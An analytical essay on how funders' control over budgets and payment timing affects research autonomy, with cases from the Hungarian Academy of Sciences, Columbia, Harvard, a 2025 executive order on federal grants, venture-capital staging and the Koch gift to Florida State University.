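Heaton, Teece and Agronin (2023), in *Dynamic capabilities and governance*, tested whether American public universities do better financially when they can move money around. They measured flexibility by how much each budget category's share of a university's spending changed from year to year. They compared this measure with annual surpluses and deficits, using more than a decade of data and controlling for size, endowment and funding structure.

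Universities that reallocated more tended to have larger surpluses. A typical annual change in the measure of reallocation could have added $10.02 million to the average university's income, according to Agronin in the press release *New study on financial management in higher ed shows that budgeting flexibility* (2022). That is about twice what a public university typically spends on scholarships.

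The researchers also sorted the universities by how strictly state governing boards regulated them, with 239 in the low group, 328 in the medium group and 1,136 in the high group. These figures total far more than the number of public four-year universities in the United States, so they may count yearly records rather than institutions. The link between flexibility and surpluses was stronger under light regulation, but accounts differ on how much stronger. According to the press release, light regulation more than doubled the effect. In a summary for the Strategic Management Society, Bahr writes that light regulation slightly amplified it while strict regulation nearly halved it. Both could be true if they use different baselines. For example, if light regulation raises the effect to 1.1 times its usual size and strict regulation cuts it to 0.5 times, the effect is 2.2 times as large under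 light regulation as under strict.

The result is about money and is very weak evidence about research freedom. A university would score well on flexibility if it closed its physics department to expand its business school, or if its spending shifted because the state had cut a programme. The cause could also run partly in the other direction, since a university with a surplus can fund new activities, which changes the proportions of its spending.

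*The Impact of State Governance Structures on Higher Education Resources and Research* (Knott and Payne, 2001) compared public universities in all fifty states from 1987 to 1997, taking account of differences between institutions, such as reputation. Universities under more decentralised statewide boards had more research funding and more academic publications, although the effect occurred mostly at universities that grant doctorates. But this study, too, measured the amount of research rather than who chose it, and the Nordic interviews suggest that researchers can publish more while having less choice over what they study.

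Earlier findings on quality conflicted. Knott and Payne report that in 1997 Volkwein and Malik found no relationship between a university's autonomy and its quality, and attributed quality to the size and wealth of the state and the institution. In 1995, Eykamp had found that autonomy in decision-making explained between a third and a half of a standard deviation in quality. But he appears to have counted external grants as part of financial autonomy, and good universities win more grants whether or not their state gives them autonomy.

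### The case for tight budgets

Supporters of tighter control argue that a public university spends other people's money and should follow public priorities. They also complain that neighbouring universities duplicate expensive graduate programmes, and that tuition rises faster than inflation. Between 1985 and the end of the 1990s, such concerns helped persuade 22 American states to change how they governed universities, mostly by centralising control.

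Critics most often accuse universities of waste. *The Cost of Excess* (2021), a report by the advocacy group American Council of Trustees and Alumni, used data from more than 1,500 institutions to argue that heavy spending can drive up tuition while doing little for graduation rates. According to *Study Snapshot*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association, public research universities were 28.5% cost-inefficient overall between 2005 and 2015, and the most research-intensive were the least efficient. Some of this may be real waste, but a university that tries many uncertain ideas will also look inefficient, because it pays for failures that produce little measurable output.

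A study of tuition by Lowry (2000), summarised by Knott and Payne, is better evidence for control. Universities with more independence from elected officials charged students about $1,050 to $1,150 more a year, and spent the difference on functions that mostly benefited staff and administrators. This complicates the finding about surpluses by Heaton and colleagues, because autonomy may improve a university's finances partly through higher tuition rather than better management.

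These concerns do not justify every restriction. A state that wants to keep two universities from opening duplicate law schools needs control over new degree programmes, but it does not need to approve each teaching assistant. Excessive tuition is a reason to regulate tuition or to change who appoints the board, which Lowry thought mattered more than detailed rules. Stopping a virus research group from moving money from sequencing to air samplers would not help with either problem.

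Hawai'i's teacher shortage is a harder case because legislators objected to the university's priorities. Receipts would only have confirmed that the university had spent its money elsewhere. A broadly worded earmark with new money attached would have addressed their concern while restricting autonomy the least, and several people at the university told Taira that they would accept one. But Hawai'i could not afford the extra money in the 1990s.

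## Delayed, frozen and cancelled payments

A funder can also put pressure on an institution by paying late, even if the grant's size and permitted costs stay the same. Wages and rent are due every month whether or not the grant has arrived. An institution that cannot cover them must either drop research or agree to whatever would get the grant paid, and it may have only weeks to decide.

### What a late payment costs

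Suppose an institute spends €1 million a month, €650,000 of it on salaries and rent. It has €2 million in reserve and a single funder, which normally pays monthly. The funder stops paying in January, then on 1 April pays everything it owes and resumes monthly payments, so the institute still receives its full €12 million for the year.

If the institute spends as usual, its reserves run out at the end of February. To reach April, it has to cut spending to about €667,000 a month, which leaves €17,000 instead of the usual €350,000 for everything except salaries and rent. Staff still come to work, but most have very little to work with. The money that arrives in April is too late for measurements that should have been taken in the winter. If the funder also bans carrying money over to the next year, the institute may have to return some of it in December.

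The institute could cover the gap by borrowing €1 million at the start of each month and repaying it all on 1 April. At 6% a year, this would cost about €30,000, or 0.25% of the annual budget. But a bank will offer that rate only if it believes that the funder will pay in April, and in January nobody at the institute can promise that. An institute can plan around a three-month delay that its funder announces a year ahead, but a delay of the same length could close it if nobody knows when the money will arrive.

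Waiting does the funder little harm, since it keeps the money in the meantime, but the institute can hold out only as long as its reserves last. This is why a freeze, in which the funder stops paying and leaves open whether it will resume, can be harder to manage than a cancellation. After a cancellation, the institute can lay people off, look for another funder or go to court. During a freeze, it tends to keep paying its staff in the hope that the money will return, so it has smaller reserves if the funder later cancels the grant.

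A delayed payment can also end up cancelled, without anyone deciding to cancel it, if the legal permission to spend the money expires. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that President Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million of spending a few days before the American financial year ended in September 2026. The law lets a president withhold money while Congress considers such a request, so the money could expire before Congress voted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the president may not use such a request to hold money past its expiry, but the administration disagrees. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4.9 billion in a similar way during litigation, without ruling on whether this was lawful. Most of the $810 million was for helping refugees, not for research, but research agencies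 also depend on money that Congress approves for a limited time.

### Hungary moves the Academy's research money

The Hungarian Academy of Sciences had about 5,000 employees in 2018, half of them full-time researchers, in 15 research centres. A 1994 law guaranteed its control over its own management and finances, according to Stefano Bottoni's *War on the Academy* (2019). Bottoni worked at one of the centres and wrote as an open critic of the government.

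On 12 June 2018, two months after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán won a third election in a row, the government told the Academy that it planned to move most of its research money to a new Ministry of Innovation and Technology under László Palkovics. The Academy called the deadline for comments unrealistically short; Bottoni puts it at 54 minutes. Parliament approved the budget on 20 July. It transferred about 28 billion of the Academy's 40 billion forints a year to the ministry, according to Chemistry World, but left the total unchanged.

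Reports disagree about what share of the Academy's budget the 28 billion forints made up. *Hungary's Science and Cultural Policy* (2018), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, gives 70%, which matches a total of 40 billion. Science|Business' *Hungary’s academy of sciences continues to battle for its independence* (2019) gives 40%. The lower figure may be based on a larger total, because Palkovics later put the Academy's whole budget at 64 billion forints, and 28 billion is 44% of that. His total may have included money from outside the state budget, which Bottoni estimates supplied about a third of the research centres' funding.

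The ministry's spokesperson told Chemistry World that the change was technical, would end the fragmented management of public money, and would not affect the Academy's freedom. The government also argued on economic grounds for more applied research and less basic research. Palkovics promised to support work that served the public interest, which the ministry would define. Orbán wrote to researchers that Hungarian industry could add more value if the institutes concentrated on both basic research and innovation.

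László Lovász, a mathematician and the Academy's president, agreed that its institutes could do more for innovation and proposed discussing a new network for applied science. He said he trusted Palkovics's promise not to change how the money was divided, but objected that "guaranteeing the independence of academic research must not depend on one person". The budget let Palkovics break his promise, so the institutes had to plan for that possibility whatever he intended.

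### Salaries without materials

That autumn the Academy and the ministry set up a joint committee to audit the institutes, with each side choosing seven members. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences' *Budget debate between the MTA and the ITM* (2019) records that on 16 November the committee, including Palkovics's own delegates, unanimously recommended that he release the institutes' money for the first quarter of 2019 while the audit was under way.

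Palkovics did not release the money. On 6 December the Academy's general assembly backed the committee's request by a majority of more than 90%. Lovász said afterwards that the ministry was withholding about half of the first-quarter funding, the part for materials rather than salaries, until the two sides agreed. Palkovics had not attended the assembly, and wrote that restructuring the institutes was not its business, according to Research Professional News. He promised to pay salaries until a new structure was in place, which he planned for April. He said the Academy could cover materials for several months from its own resources, the Budapest Business Journal reported.

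If the ministry's 28 billion forints were spread evenly over the year, half of one quarter's funding was about 3.5 billion, or between 5% and 6% of the Academy's budget as Palkovics counted it. The institutes could do very little research without this small sum. Guaranteeing the salaries protected researchers from hardship, but it also let the ministry avoid a scandal over unpaid scientists while most of the pressure on the Academy remained.

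From 1 January 2019 the institutes had no operating budget. According to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences' *Aspects of and schedule for the 2019 audit*, they lacked the documents that commit public money, so they could not use their basic funding to hire researchers, buy materials or maintain equipment. The Academy asked the ministry to state its legal basis for withholding the money. It also insisted that the institutes had no resources to fill the gap. This does not contradict Palkovics, who was talking about the Academy as a whole. Bottoni also thought that the Academy could cover the losses, but only for a few months. In February, Lovász told Science|Business that the Academy was surviving by postponing programmes and scholarships and spending money meant for other purposes.

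At the end of January the ministry offered the institutes another way to get money for basic costs such as salaries and maintenance, which was to apply to an "excellence programme". Each centre had until 28 February to describe its plans for the rest of the year in 5,500 characters, including the financial tables. The ministry suggested "culture" and "family" as themes for the humanities and social sciences. The programme had about €85 million, or about 27 billion forints at the exchange rate PISM used, almost exactly what the Academy had lost in July. Universities and think tanks could also apply, so the Academy's institutes would have had to compete for their old budget, with their requests for heating and wages judged against other applicants' research proposals.

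On 12 February the Academy's board agreed that the institutes could apply only if the government restored the full 2019 budget. Two weeks later the Academy's leadership refused to take part without written guarantees.

The freeze also threatened money that did not come from the Hungarian state. An institution that hosts a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, promises to provide offices and basic equipment. The Academy's institutes relied on state money for these, and Lovász feared that the ERC would treat their inability to provide them as a breach of contract. ERC researchers may also take their grants to another country. Bottoni counts 69 grants to Hungary from the ERC and the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, of which the Academy's institutes had won 32.

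The government's motive for the freeze is disputed. A pro-government magazine, *Figyelő*, had attacked the Academy's social scientists for studying immigration, gender and gay rights. The president of the Polish Academy of Sciences told Science|Business that the government was punishing the Academy for supporting the Central European University, which a change in the law was driving out of Budapest. Lovász had said in 2018 that he did not see the transfer as retribution. The freeze is consistent with either motive for punishment, or with a sincere wish for more industrial research. The conditions for ending it are more informative. According to Bottoni, Palkovics told Lovász that they could not agree on funding unless the institutes moved to a new foundation. If that is right, the Academy could get the money back only by giving up the institutes, whatever the auditors found.

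In December 2018 the Academy's general assembly refused structural changes unless scientific analysis showed that they served the whole scientific community. By 6 May 2019 it was willing to give the government substantially more power over the institutes if they stayed with the Academy. It also asked that no change take effect before 2020 and that staff remain public servants. The government rejected these terms, and in July parliament took the institutes away from the Academy.

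### The institutes after 2019

The institutes became a separate network, now called HUN-REN. Its annual state support rose from 40 billion forints in 2024 to 89 billion in 2026, according to 444's *Újra az MTA-hoz kerülhet a kutatóhálózat, a HUN-REN neve is megváltozik* (2026), and in December 2025 it signed a framework agreement with the government for 25 years of funding. The ministry and the Academy put the 2026 figure at 85 billion, as 24.hu's *Októberben egyesülhet újra a kutatóhálózat az Akadémia alatt* (2026) reports. This fits better with the 2027 plan reported by 444, a 7.5% increase to 90.8 billion, which implies about 84.5 billion the year before. On either figure, the state ended up paying far more for institutes that the Academy no longer controlled, so saving money can't have been the main purpose of the separation.

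Payment problems returned on a smaller scale. In August 2025 the government moved four centres, for the humanities, social sciences, economics and linguistics, to Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. Portfolio's *25 százalékos béremelés jöhet a HUN-REN kutatóhálózatnál* (2026) reports that, according to the centres' leaders, 4.9 billion forints meant for them never arrived and their staff missed a 30% pay rise. HUN-REN replied that it could raise these salaries from its own budget only if the government changed their funding contract.

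Orbán's party lost power in 2026, and the new government under Péter Magyar agreed with the Academy in July to reunite the network. Infostart's *Hét évvel ezelőtti döntést fordítana vissza a kormány* (2026) reports that the government put a bill before parliament on 17 November, four days before its own public consultation was due to end. Under the bill, the Academy would become the network's legal founder, the money would return to the Academy's part of the state budget, and the four centres would rejoin on 1 February 2027. According to Infostart's *Elindult a társadalmi egyeztetés az akadémiai kutatóhálózatról* (2026), the governing body would have eleven voting members: three chosen by the Academy's leadership, three by the minister, three by the heads of the institutes, one by a trade union, and a president selected by open competition.

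The Academy Staff Forum, which researchers founded during the 2019 dispute, wants the government to withdraw the bill. It argues that the Academy's role would be nominal and that about half the text repeats the old law, according to Világgazdaság's *Váratlan* (2026). The Academy would indeed appoint no more members than the minister. But the minister would no longer have the control over money that Palkovics used in 2019, and the Academy's president would employ the head of the network.

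András Stipsicz, the network's interim president, said in Infostart's *A HUN-REN elnöke az InfoRádióban* (2026) that the years of reorganisation had broken the momentum of Hungarian science. He cited ERC grants, in which Hungary led its region in the early 2010s but now struggles to stay in the middle. The decline casts doubt on the government's claim that the changes would make Hungarian research more competitive, but it doesn't show how much harm the freeze did, because other countries may have improved.

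### Columbia negotiates

American universities have far more sources of income than the Hungarian institutes did, so they are a harder test of what a funder can achieve by stopping payments. On 7 March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of federal grants and contracts with Columbia University, saying it had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. The complaint had some substance, since Columbia's own task force on antisemitism had reported serious problems the year before. But much of the cancelled money paid for medical research unrelated to the harassment.

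On 13 March officials sent Columbia a list of steps it had to take before they would discuss its funding. One was to remove its department of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African studies from the faculty's control for at least five years. On 21 March Columbia accepted much of the list. It restricted masks at protests, gave 36 campus officers the power to make arrests, and appointed a senior administrator to review its regional studies programmes, beginning with those on the Middle East.

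The government did not restore the money. In May, Columbia laid off nearly 180 people whose work the cancelled grants had supported. Pfeffer and Salancik would have expected this, since complying with one demand encourages more demands.

Columbia and the federal government signed an agreement on 23 July. Columbia promised to pay the government $200 million over three years, pay another $21 million to settle claims of discrimination against Jewish employees, and accept an outside monitor. It did not admit wrongdoing. The government agreed to restore most of the grants it had ended or paused in March and to let Columbia compete for new ones. Columbia was mainly paying for access to future federal money, which it valued in the billions. Paying $221 million only to recover $400 million in grants would have been a very bad deal.

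The agreement expressly denies the government any authority over faculty hiring, admissions decisions or the content of academic speech. Columbia therefore formally kept the core of its academic autonomy, but it had already begun reviewing its Middle Eastern programmes while its grants were cancelled.

### Harvard sues

Harvard received a similar letter in April 2025, demanding sweeping changes to how it handled protests, academic matters and admissions. It refused on 14 April, and the government froze more than $2.2 billion in grants the same day. Harvard sued a week later. In May, agencies sent letters cancelling the frozen grants and ended others worth about $450 million, which is why accounts of the case give different totals. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* gives the $2.2 billion originally frozen. For the sum at issue in court,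 KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026) gives more than $2.6 billion, and The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) gives nearly $2.7 billion.

In September 2025 federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the university for rejecting its demands, and that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. Payments have since resumed.

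Part of the case concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Before an agency cuts off funds under Title VI, it must try to get the recipient to comply voluntarily, offer a hearing, make a formal finding, and then report to Congress and wait 30 days. These steps protect the recipient's income while the facts are in dispute. If the agency freezes funds on the day of a refusal, the university loses the money before it can dispute the facts.

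The government appealed, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October 2026. By then the government had largely stopped arguing about antisemitism. Its lawyer, Michael Velchik, argued that Harvard's right to the money came from its grant agreements, which made this a contract dispute that only the Court of Federal Claims in Washington could decide. "There's no First Amendment right to money," he told the judges. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the case was about retaliation for protected speech and that restoring the grants was the proper remedy.

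The choice of court matters because the Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken agreement but generally cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant. A laboratory whose case is heard there could close years before it wins compensation.

The government's argument has legal support. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court sent challenges to cancelled health research grants towards the claims court. One of the three judges in Boston, Joshua Dunlap, asked whether Burroughs had in effect ordered the government to pay a debt. Another, Sandra Lynch, was sceptical of how the government had acted, pointing out that it had announced the terminations without any investigation. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), published on 20 November, mentions the hearing but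 no decision.

The same commentary covers *Trump v. Thakur*, a case about grants that the administration cancelled under its orders against diversity programmes. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear it. This left in force a ruling that lets some of the researchers challenge their terminations in ordinary federal courts, because the government had objected to the viewpoint of their work. The other researchers, who had no free speech claim, must go to the claims court. An agency that writes down a political reason for ending a grant is therefore easier to stop than one that gives a bland reason or none.

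### The order on federal grants

On 7 August 2025, between Columbia's settlement and Harvard's victory, Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which would make it easier to stop almost any discretionary grant. The Federal Register published the full text as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025).

In the order's opening section, the government argues that other researchers cannot reproduce many taxpayer-funded findings, that a substantial part of many university grants goes to buildings and administration, and that applicants who can afford legal and technical help have an advantage. It also objects to grants for "far-left initiatives" and to funding for unsafe virus research in Wuhan. These complaints rest on a democratic argument that voters choose a government to set priorities, and that a new president should not have to keep paying for a predecessor's choices.

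That argument is strongest for new grants, where the order also gives political appointees the final decision and makes scientific reviewers' advice non-binding. It is weaker for grants that are partly finished. If an agency cancels a three-year, $3 million study after spending $2 million, it saves $1 million but may get nothing usable for the $2 million. Cancelling makes sense if the study was worthless from the start. If the study was sound and only the priorities have changed, the government could let it finish and decline to renew it. Ending a grant early also doesn't make results easier to reproduce.

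The order requires agencies to make all discretionary grants open to "termination for convenience", including when priorities change. The term comes from government purchasing, where an agency can end a contract without claiming that the supplier did anything wrong. Agencies must add a termination clause to new grants, to any award they amend and, as far as the law permits, to existing grants. A laboratory that needs an amendment to extend its project by six months may therefore have to accept that the agency can end its grant at any time.

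A law firm, writing on Mondaq, interprets this as an admission that most existing grants did not allow such terminations. The government has some room to disagree, because the order also lets agencies "clarify" that they already had the power. Many grants contain a clause about awards that no longer serve "agency priorities", but the two sides dispute whether it covers priorities an agency adopts after making the award. A federal judge in Massachusetts has ruled that the government cannot end existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities. The government asked her to suspend the ruling during its appeal (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*). She refused on 3 November and criticised the government for deliberately slowing the case down (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*).

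The terms on drawing down funds have had less attention, although they may matter more from month to month. Recipients draw down a grant by taking instalments from the government's account as costs arise. Under the order, agencies should write future agreements that require recipients to get the agency's express permission before drawing down funds for a specific project, and to explain each request in writing. Agencies need do this only "to the extent practicable and consistent with applicable law".

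If a recipient can draw money as needed, an official who wants to stop a payment has to act, and can be asked why. If every payment needs approval, the official can stop one by not answering the request. A university that draws monthly on each of 1,000 federal grants would need 12,000 approvals a year. Some would be late because officials were overworked, and the university would find it very hard to tell these from those delayed on purpose.

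In May 2026 the budget office proposed a grant rule that would turn much of the order into binding regulation. The office received at least 164,000 comments on the rule, many of them critical, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate's spending committee, supports keeping the rule blocked after the current block ends on 11 December (Quinn, *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills*, 2026). In early December the budget office was preparing for another stopgap budget, lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

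But the order remains in force, and it addresses the agencies directly. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Education have proposed rules that mirror the blocked one. NASA and the departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing have tried to put parts of it into their grant policies. More than 100 organisations told Congress in November that this contradicts the law it passed in September.

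### Reserves, lawsuits and concessions

The Hungarian Academy, Columbia and Harvard all faced a government that stopped paying and named conditions, but they were not equally able to wait.

| | Hungarian Academy | Columbia | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money stopped | Institutes' operating budget, from January 2019 | About $400 million, from March 2025 | About $2.65 billion, from April 2025 |
| Means of holding out | Reserves for a few months | Endowment of about $15 billion | Endowment of about $53 billion; $750 million in new bonds |
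| Response | Refused, then offered the government more power | Negotiated | Sued |
| Given up | The institutes | $221 million, an outside monitor, new campus rules | Nothing under the court's ruling |
| Regained | State funding, under new management | Most of the grants | The grants, while the appeal continues |

The institutes could not borrow, because a bank would have wanted to know when their budget would arrive and the ministry would not say. Harvard, by contrast, had announced its bond issue a week before the freeze, and in May it set aside $250 million of its own money to keep research going, so it could wait nearly five months for a judgment. Even so, $250 million is less than a tenth of the grants at stake, and donors restrict how universities may spend much of their endowments.

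Wealth does not fully explain the difference. Columbia could also afford lawyers and some months of research, but it chose to negotiate. Two organisations of university teachers sued over its grants, and a judge dismissed their case in June 2025, partly because Columbia had not joined it. The Academy also had a reasonable legal argument. Bottoni reports that its lawyers thought the government was breaking both the 1994 law and its own budget. But the government held the money and also had the votes to change the law, which it did in July 2019. American universities had more protection, because the president could not rewrite the First Amendment or Title VI, and judges were willing to enforce them against him.

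Harvard's record is also more mixed than the table suggests. It renamed its diversity office a week after it sued. The university may have wanted to do this anyway, and the timing alone doesn't show whether funding pressure caused the change.

Burroughs's ruling restored Harvard's grants, but not everything the university had lost. A researcher who had taken another job in June did not have to return in September, and a clinical trial that had missed follow-up visits could not recover the missing data. The ruling also left in place other pressure on Harvard, including the administration's efforts to stop it from enrolling foreign students and threats to its tax exemption. A court can forbid an agency to retaliate, but because most proposals fail, a scientist whose next one is rejected will rarely be able to show that retaliation was the reason.

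Until the First Circuit rules, Harvard must plan for the possibility that the payments will stop again. A careful head of department will hesitate to offer a five-year post on a grant that an appeals court could take away within months. In Hungary, the network that replaced the Academy's own was still using Academy buildings rent-free in November 2026, although, according to Stipsicz, the Constitutional Court had called for an end to this.

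## Payment in stages and renewal decisions

The governments in Budapest and Washington froze research money that recipients were counting on. A funder can also write the right to interrupt payments into the agreement. Under staged disbursement, it promises a sum but pays it in instalments, called tranches, and can hold back any of them or make them conditional. It may then be able to stop paying without breaking any promise.

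### The option to stop

Economists have studied staged payment most closely in venture capital, where investment firms buy shares in young companies that may never make a profit. These investors usually pay in stages, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI. Before each new payment, the investor can see how the company is doing and choose to stop.

Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a one in five chance of success. If it succeeds, the investor's shares will be worth $40 million, and otherwise nothing. Paying everything at once would mean spending $10 million for an expected return of $8 million, so the investor should refuse. But suppose the investor can pay $2 million for a year's work that will show whether the product functions, and pay the other $8 million only if it does. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.2 × 8 = $3.6 million, and the expected profit is $4.4 million. The start-up gets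 its money only because the investor can stop after the first payment. This option is worth less if the first year's results are inconclusive, as they often will be.

In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) examined which companies investors watch most closely. He started from agency costs, the losses an investor suffers when managers use its money for their own ends. He expected these to be highest in companies that own few tangible assets, whose assets are specialised, and whose value lies mostly in future growth.

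Data from a random sample of 794 companies supported Gompers. Investors monitored more often in industries where companies had a smaller proportion of tangible assets, spent more on research, and had market values further above the values recorded in their accounts. They concentrated on young and high-technology companies, about which outsiders know least. They gathered information periodically and, as he puts it, kept the option to drop projects that had little chance of going public (selling shares on a stock exchange).

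A research institute has the same traits in an extreme form. Most of its value is in what its staff know, and a half-finished study could be sold for almost nothing. By Gompers's reasoning, a funder should monitor such an institute closely and pay it in small installments.

That reasoning works for a start-up because the investor and the founders mostly want the same thing. A product that nobody will buy hurts both, and stopping early lets the founders try something else. Customers and stock-market investors eventually decide what the company is worth, and neither side controls them. A research group, however, can displease its funder by doing its job well. If a trial shows that a company's drug is useless, the research has succeeded, but the company can still use its option to stop and withhold the next payment. The funder may sincerely believe that the work was bad, since people tend to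 look harder for flaws in results they dislike.

Investors who pay in stages also tend to hold other powers. Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, studied 67 investments by 11 venture capital firms. Their results suggest that the firms designed contracts largely around agency and hold-up problems, and that firms with more control intervened more in management. A founder may consider this a fair exchange for capital and advice, but a funder who intervenes in a research institute's management limits its autonomy.

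### One pledge on three schedules

Suppose the invented institute's main funder has pledged $10 million over five years, and the director again has a finding that the funder will dislike. As before, the chance of losing the funder (p) is one in four, and the replacement funding available (A) is $3 million. Publication must therefore be worth more than p × (R − A), where R is the money still expected. The table shows this threshold just after the first payment.

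| Schedule | Pledged money still to come | Threshold, no renewal expected | Threshold, expected renewal worth $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | $0 | $0 | $0.25 million |
| Five annual tranches of $2 million | $8 million | $1.25 million | $2.25 million |
| Twenty quarterly tranches of $0.5 million | $9.5 million | $1.625 million | $2.625 million |

If no renewal is expected, the formula would give a negative number in the first row. The threshold there is zero instead, because the institute has lost nothing it would need to replace.

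Moving from annual to quarterly tranches puts another $1.5 million at risk, which raises the threshold by $0.375 million. It also reduces how long the institute could keep going after a tranche, counting its $0.5 million in reserves, from fifteen months to six. Under the quarterly schedule, a replacement that took nine months to arrange would come too late, and the threshold would be $2.375 million rather than $1.625 million.

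The pressure eases as the funder pays out the grant. If the institute could raise the $3 million evenly over the four remaining years, each annual payment would lower the threshold by about $0.31 million, until the threshold reached zero after the last payment. A director with an unwelcome finding in the first year therefore has a reason to hold it back until the fifth. Nobody would have suppressed the finding, and the director could truthfully say that the team was still checking it.

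The hope of renewal removes much of the benefit of waiting. An even chance of another $8 million is worth $4 million on average, and the institute can lose that chance under any payment schedule, even one that secures the present grant by paying it all at once.

The last column probably understates this effect, because it uses the same one in four chance for a cancelled grant and a refused renewal, and a funder can refuse a renewal more easily than cancel a grant. If the institute had a one in two chance of losing its renewal by publishing, the threshold under a single payment would be $0.5 million instead of $0.25 million.

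A single payment has drawbacks for the institute too. A funder that can't stop paying partway through may pledge less, say $4 million now instead of $10 million in stages, and a director who expects few findings the funder would dislike could sensibly prefer the larger sum. The funder also has good reasons to want the option to stop that are unrelated to findings. The lead researcher might leave in the second year, or the institute might spend the money on something else. How much staged payment limits the institute's autonomy therefore depends largely on the conditions under which the agreement lets the funder stop, and on who decides whether they have been met.

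### The Koch gift to Florida State University

In 2008 Florida State University accepted a gift for its economics department from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, a billionaire industrialist who opposes most government regulation of business. The plan covered five professorships, a teaching post and an undergraduate programme. According to *A gift too far* (Morgan, 2011), the foundation promised $1.5 million of a $6.59 million budget over six years, and the university was to find the rest.

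The foundation chose a three-member advisory board after consulting the department's chair. The board reviewed the department's list of candidates and later its finalist, and no money for a post could be released without the board's approval, Inside Higher Ed reported. In the first round, in 2009, Koch rejected nearly 60% of the faculty's suggestions, according to *Billionaire's role in hiring decisions at Florida State University raises questions* (Hundley, 2011). The university's president, Eric Barron, said that the board had cut the list from 50 candidates to 17, which would be a 66% rejection rate. The department hired two assistant professors.

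The foundation could also end its funding at short notice. UnKoch My Campus' *Violations of Academic Freedom, Faculty Governance, and Academic Integrity* (2016), a report by a group that campaigns against Koch's gifts, quotes an attachment that let the foundation terminate on 15 days' notice unless the university corrected the fault. Clemson University and West Virginia University accepted similar terms in 2009, although West Virginia's 15 days were business days. At both, the foundation could stop paying during the notice period and afterwards demand any unspent money back.

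The foundation had broad grounds for leaving. It could withhold money if, in its own "reasonable discretion", this was necessary to protect the programme's purposes, which were to advance the understanding and practice of principles such as individual freedom, private property and the rule of law. If an economist found that a regulation saved lives at low cost, the foundation would decide whether the work advanced the understanding of these principles or undermined their practice. Koch's brother David had described the family's approach in an interview published in 2007. If recipients "start doing things we don't agree with," he said, "we withdraw funding."

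Barron argued that none of this infringed academic freedom, because only the faculty could propose a candidate and the university could still use other money to hire someone the board had refused. He compared the board to one that oversees a grant for sacred music and turns down a jazz musician. David Rasmussen, the dean responsible for the department, told Hundley that the two new professors allowed him to offer eight more courses a year and that refusing the gift would have been irresponsible.

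Barron's point about other money is weaker than it sounds. FSU Progress Coalition and UnKoch My Campus' *A Student Review of FSU Gift Acceptance Policy* (2015) quotes another passage of the attachment, in which both sides acknowledged that the university would not otherwise have hired people for these posts. If so, refusing to fund a candidate came close to blocking the hire. His music example also assumes that the donor cares only about the subject, but a donor who pays for research on regulation may dislike its conclusions.

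The two professors had more protection than the exit terms suggest. Bruce Benson, the department's chair, told Hundley that the university had promised to keep people in tenure-track posts if the foundation withdrew. The university would have had about two weeks to find their salaries, so the pressure to keep Koch satisfied fell on administrators rather than the researchers.

The evidence on the professors' work supports the same conclusion. In 2011 a faculty committee reviewed the agreement. An early draft by co-chair Jayne Standley, reprinted in the student review, found undue outside influence and recommended that the university consider ending the agreement. The final version recommended suspending parts of it until both sides had revised them. Yet even the draft reported that the economics faculty unanimously considered the two professors outstanding scholars, with no limits on their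 research or teaching.

The foundation had helped to choose the professors, so this is less reassuring than it looks. The Center for Public Integrity's *Koch foundation proposal to college* includes a 2007 memo in which Benson told colleagues that the foundation could not tell the university whom to hire, but would use "contractual terms and monitoring" to keep appointments in line with its intentions. Benson, who called himself a libertarian anarchist, sent Koch annual reports on the professors' publications, speeches and classes. He told Hundley that the foundation was content so far, and that he agreed with the Kochs' beliefs whether or not they gave money.

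Accounts differ on whether the foundation also paid to keep him as chair. According to the 2007 documents, it was willing to give the university an extra $105,000 to keep him for another three years. Benson told the Center for Public Integrity that very early on the two sides dropped the idea of supporting his salary, and that Koch's money was not a factor in his staying. According to the student review, he received the $105,000 as a bonus.

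### What the 2013 revision changed

The university and the foundation revised their agreement in February 2013. Academe Blog's *An MOU Relating to a Grant from the Koch Foundation* (2015) reproduces most of the new text, which reverses the order of steps for professorships. The department chooses a candidate, the dean approves, the department makes an offer, and only then does the dean ask the foundation to fund the post. The foundation's refusal must not endanger the offer. A later clause leaves this slightly unclear. It permits job offers only after the "review and approval process" in that same provision is complete, but doesn't specify whose approval is required.

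The advisory board now had two members from the economics department and one from the foundation. Its decisions still had to be unanimous, so the foundation's representative could block any of them. The student review argues that Koch continued to choose all three members. The agreement is ambiguous on this, but it allows the "appointing party" to replace an unsatisfactory member, which suggests that more than one party made appointments.

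The clearest case of staged payment was the post of teaching specialist, who would teach mostly undergraduates. The donor would pay for the post in five instalments, the first after a month's employment and the others on its next four anniversaries. Each renewal required both the department and the advisory board to be satisfied that the teacher was advancing the programme's purposes. One Koch representative could therefore hold up the money for the post once a year, even though the text allowed another donor to pay for it.

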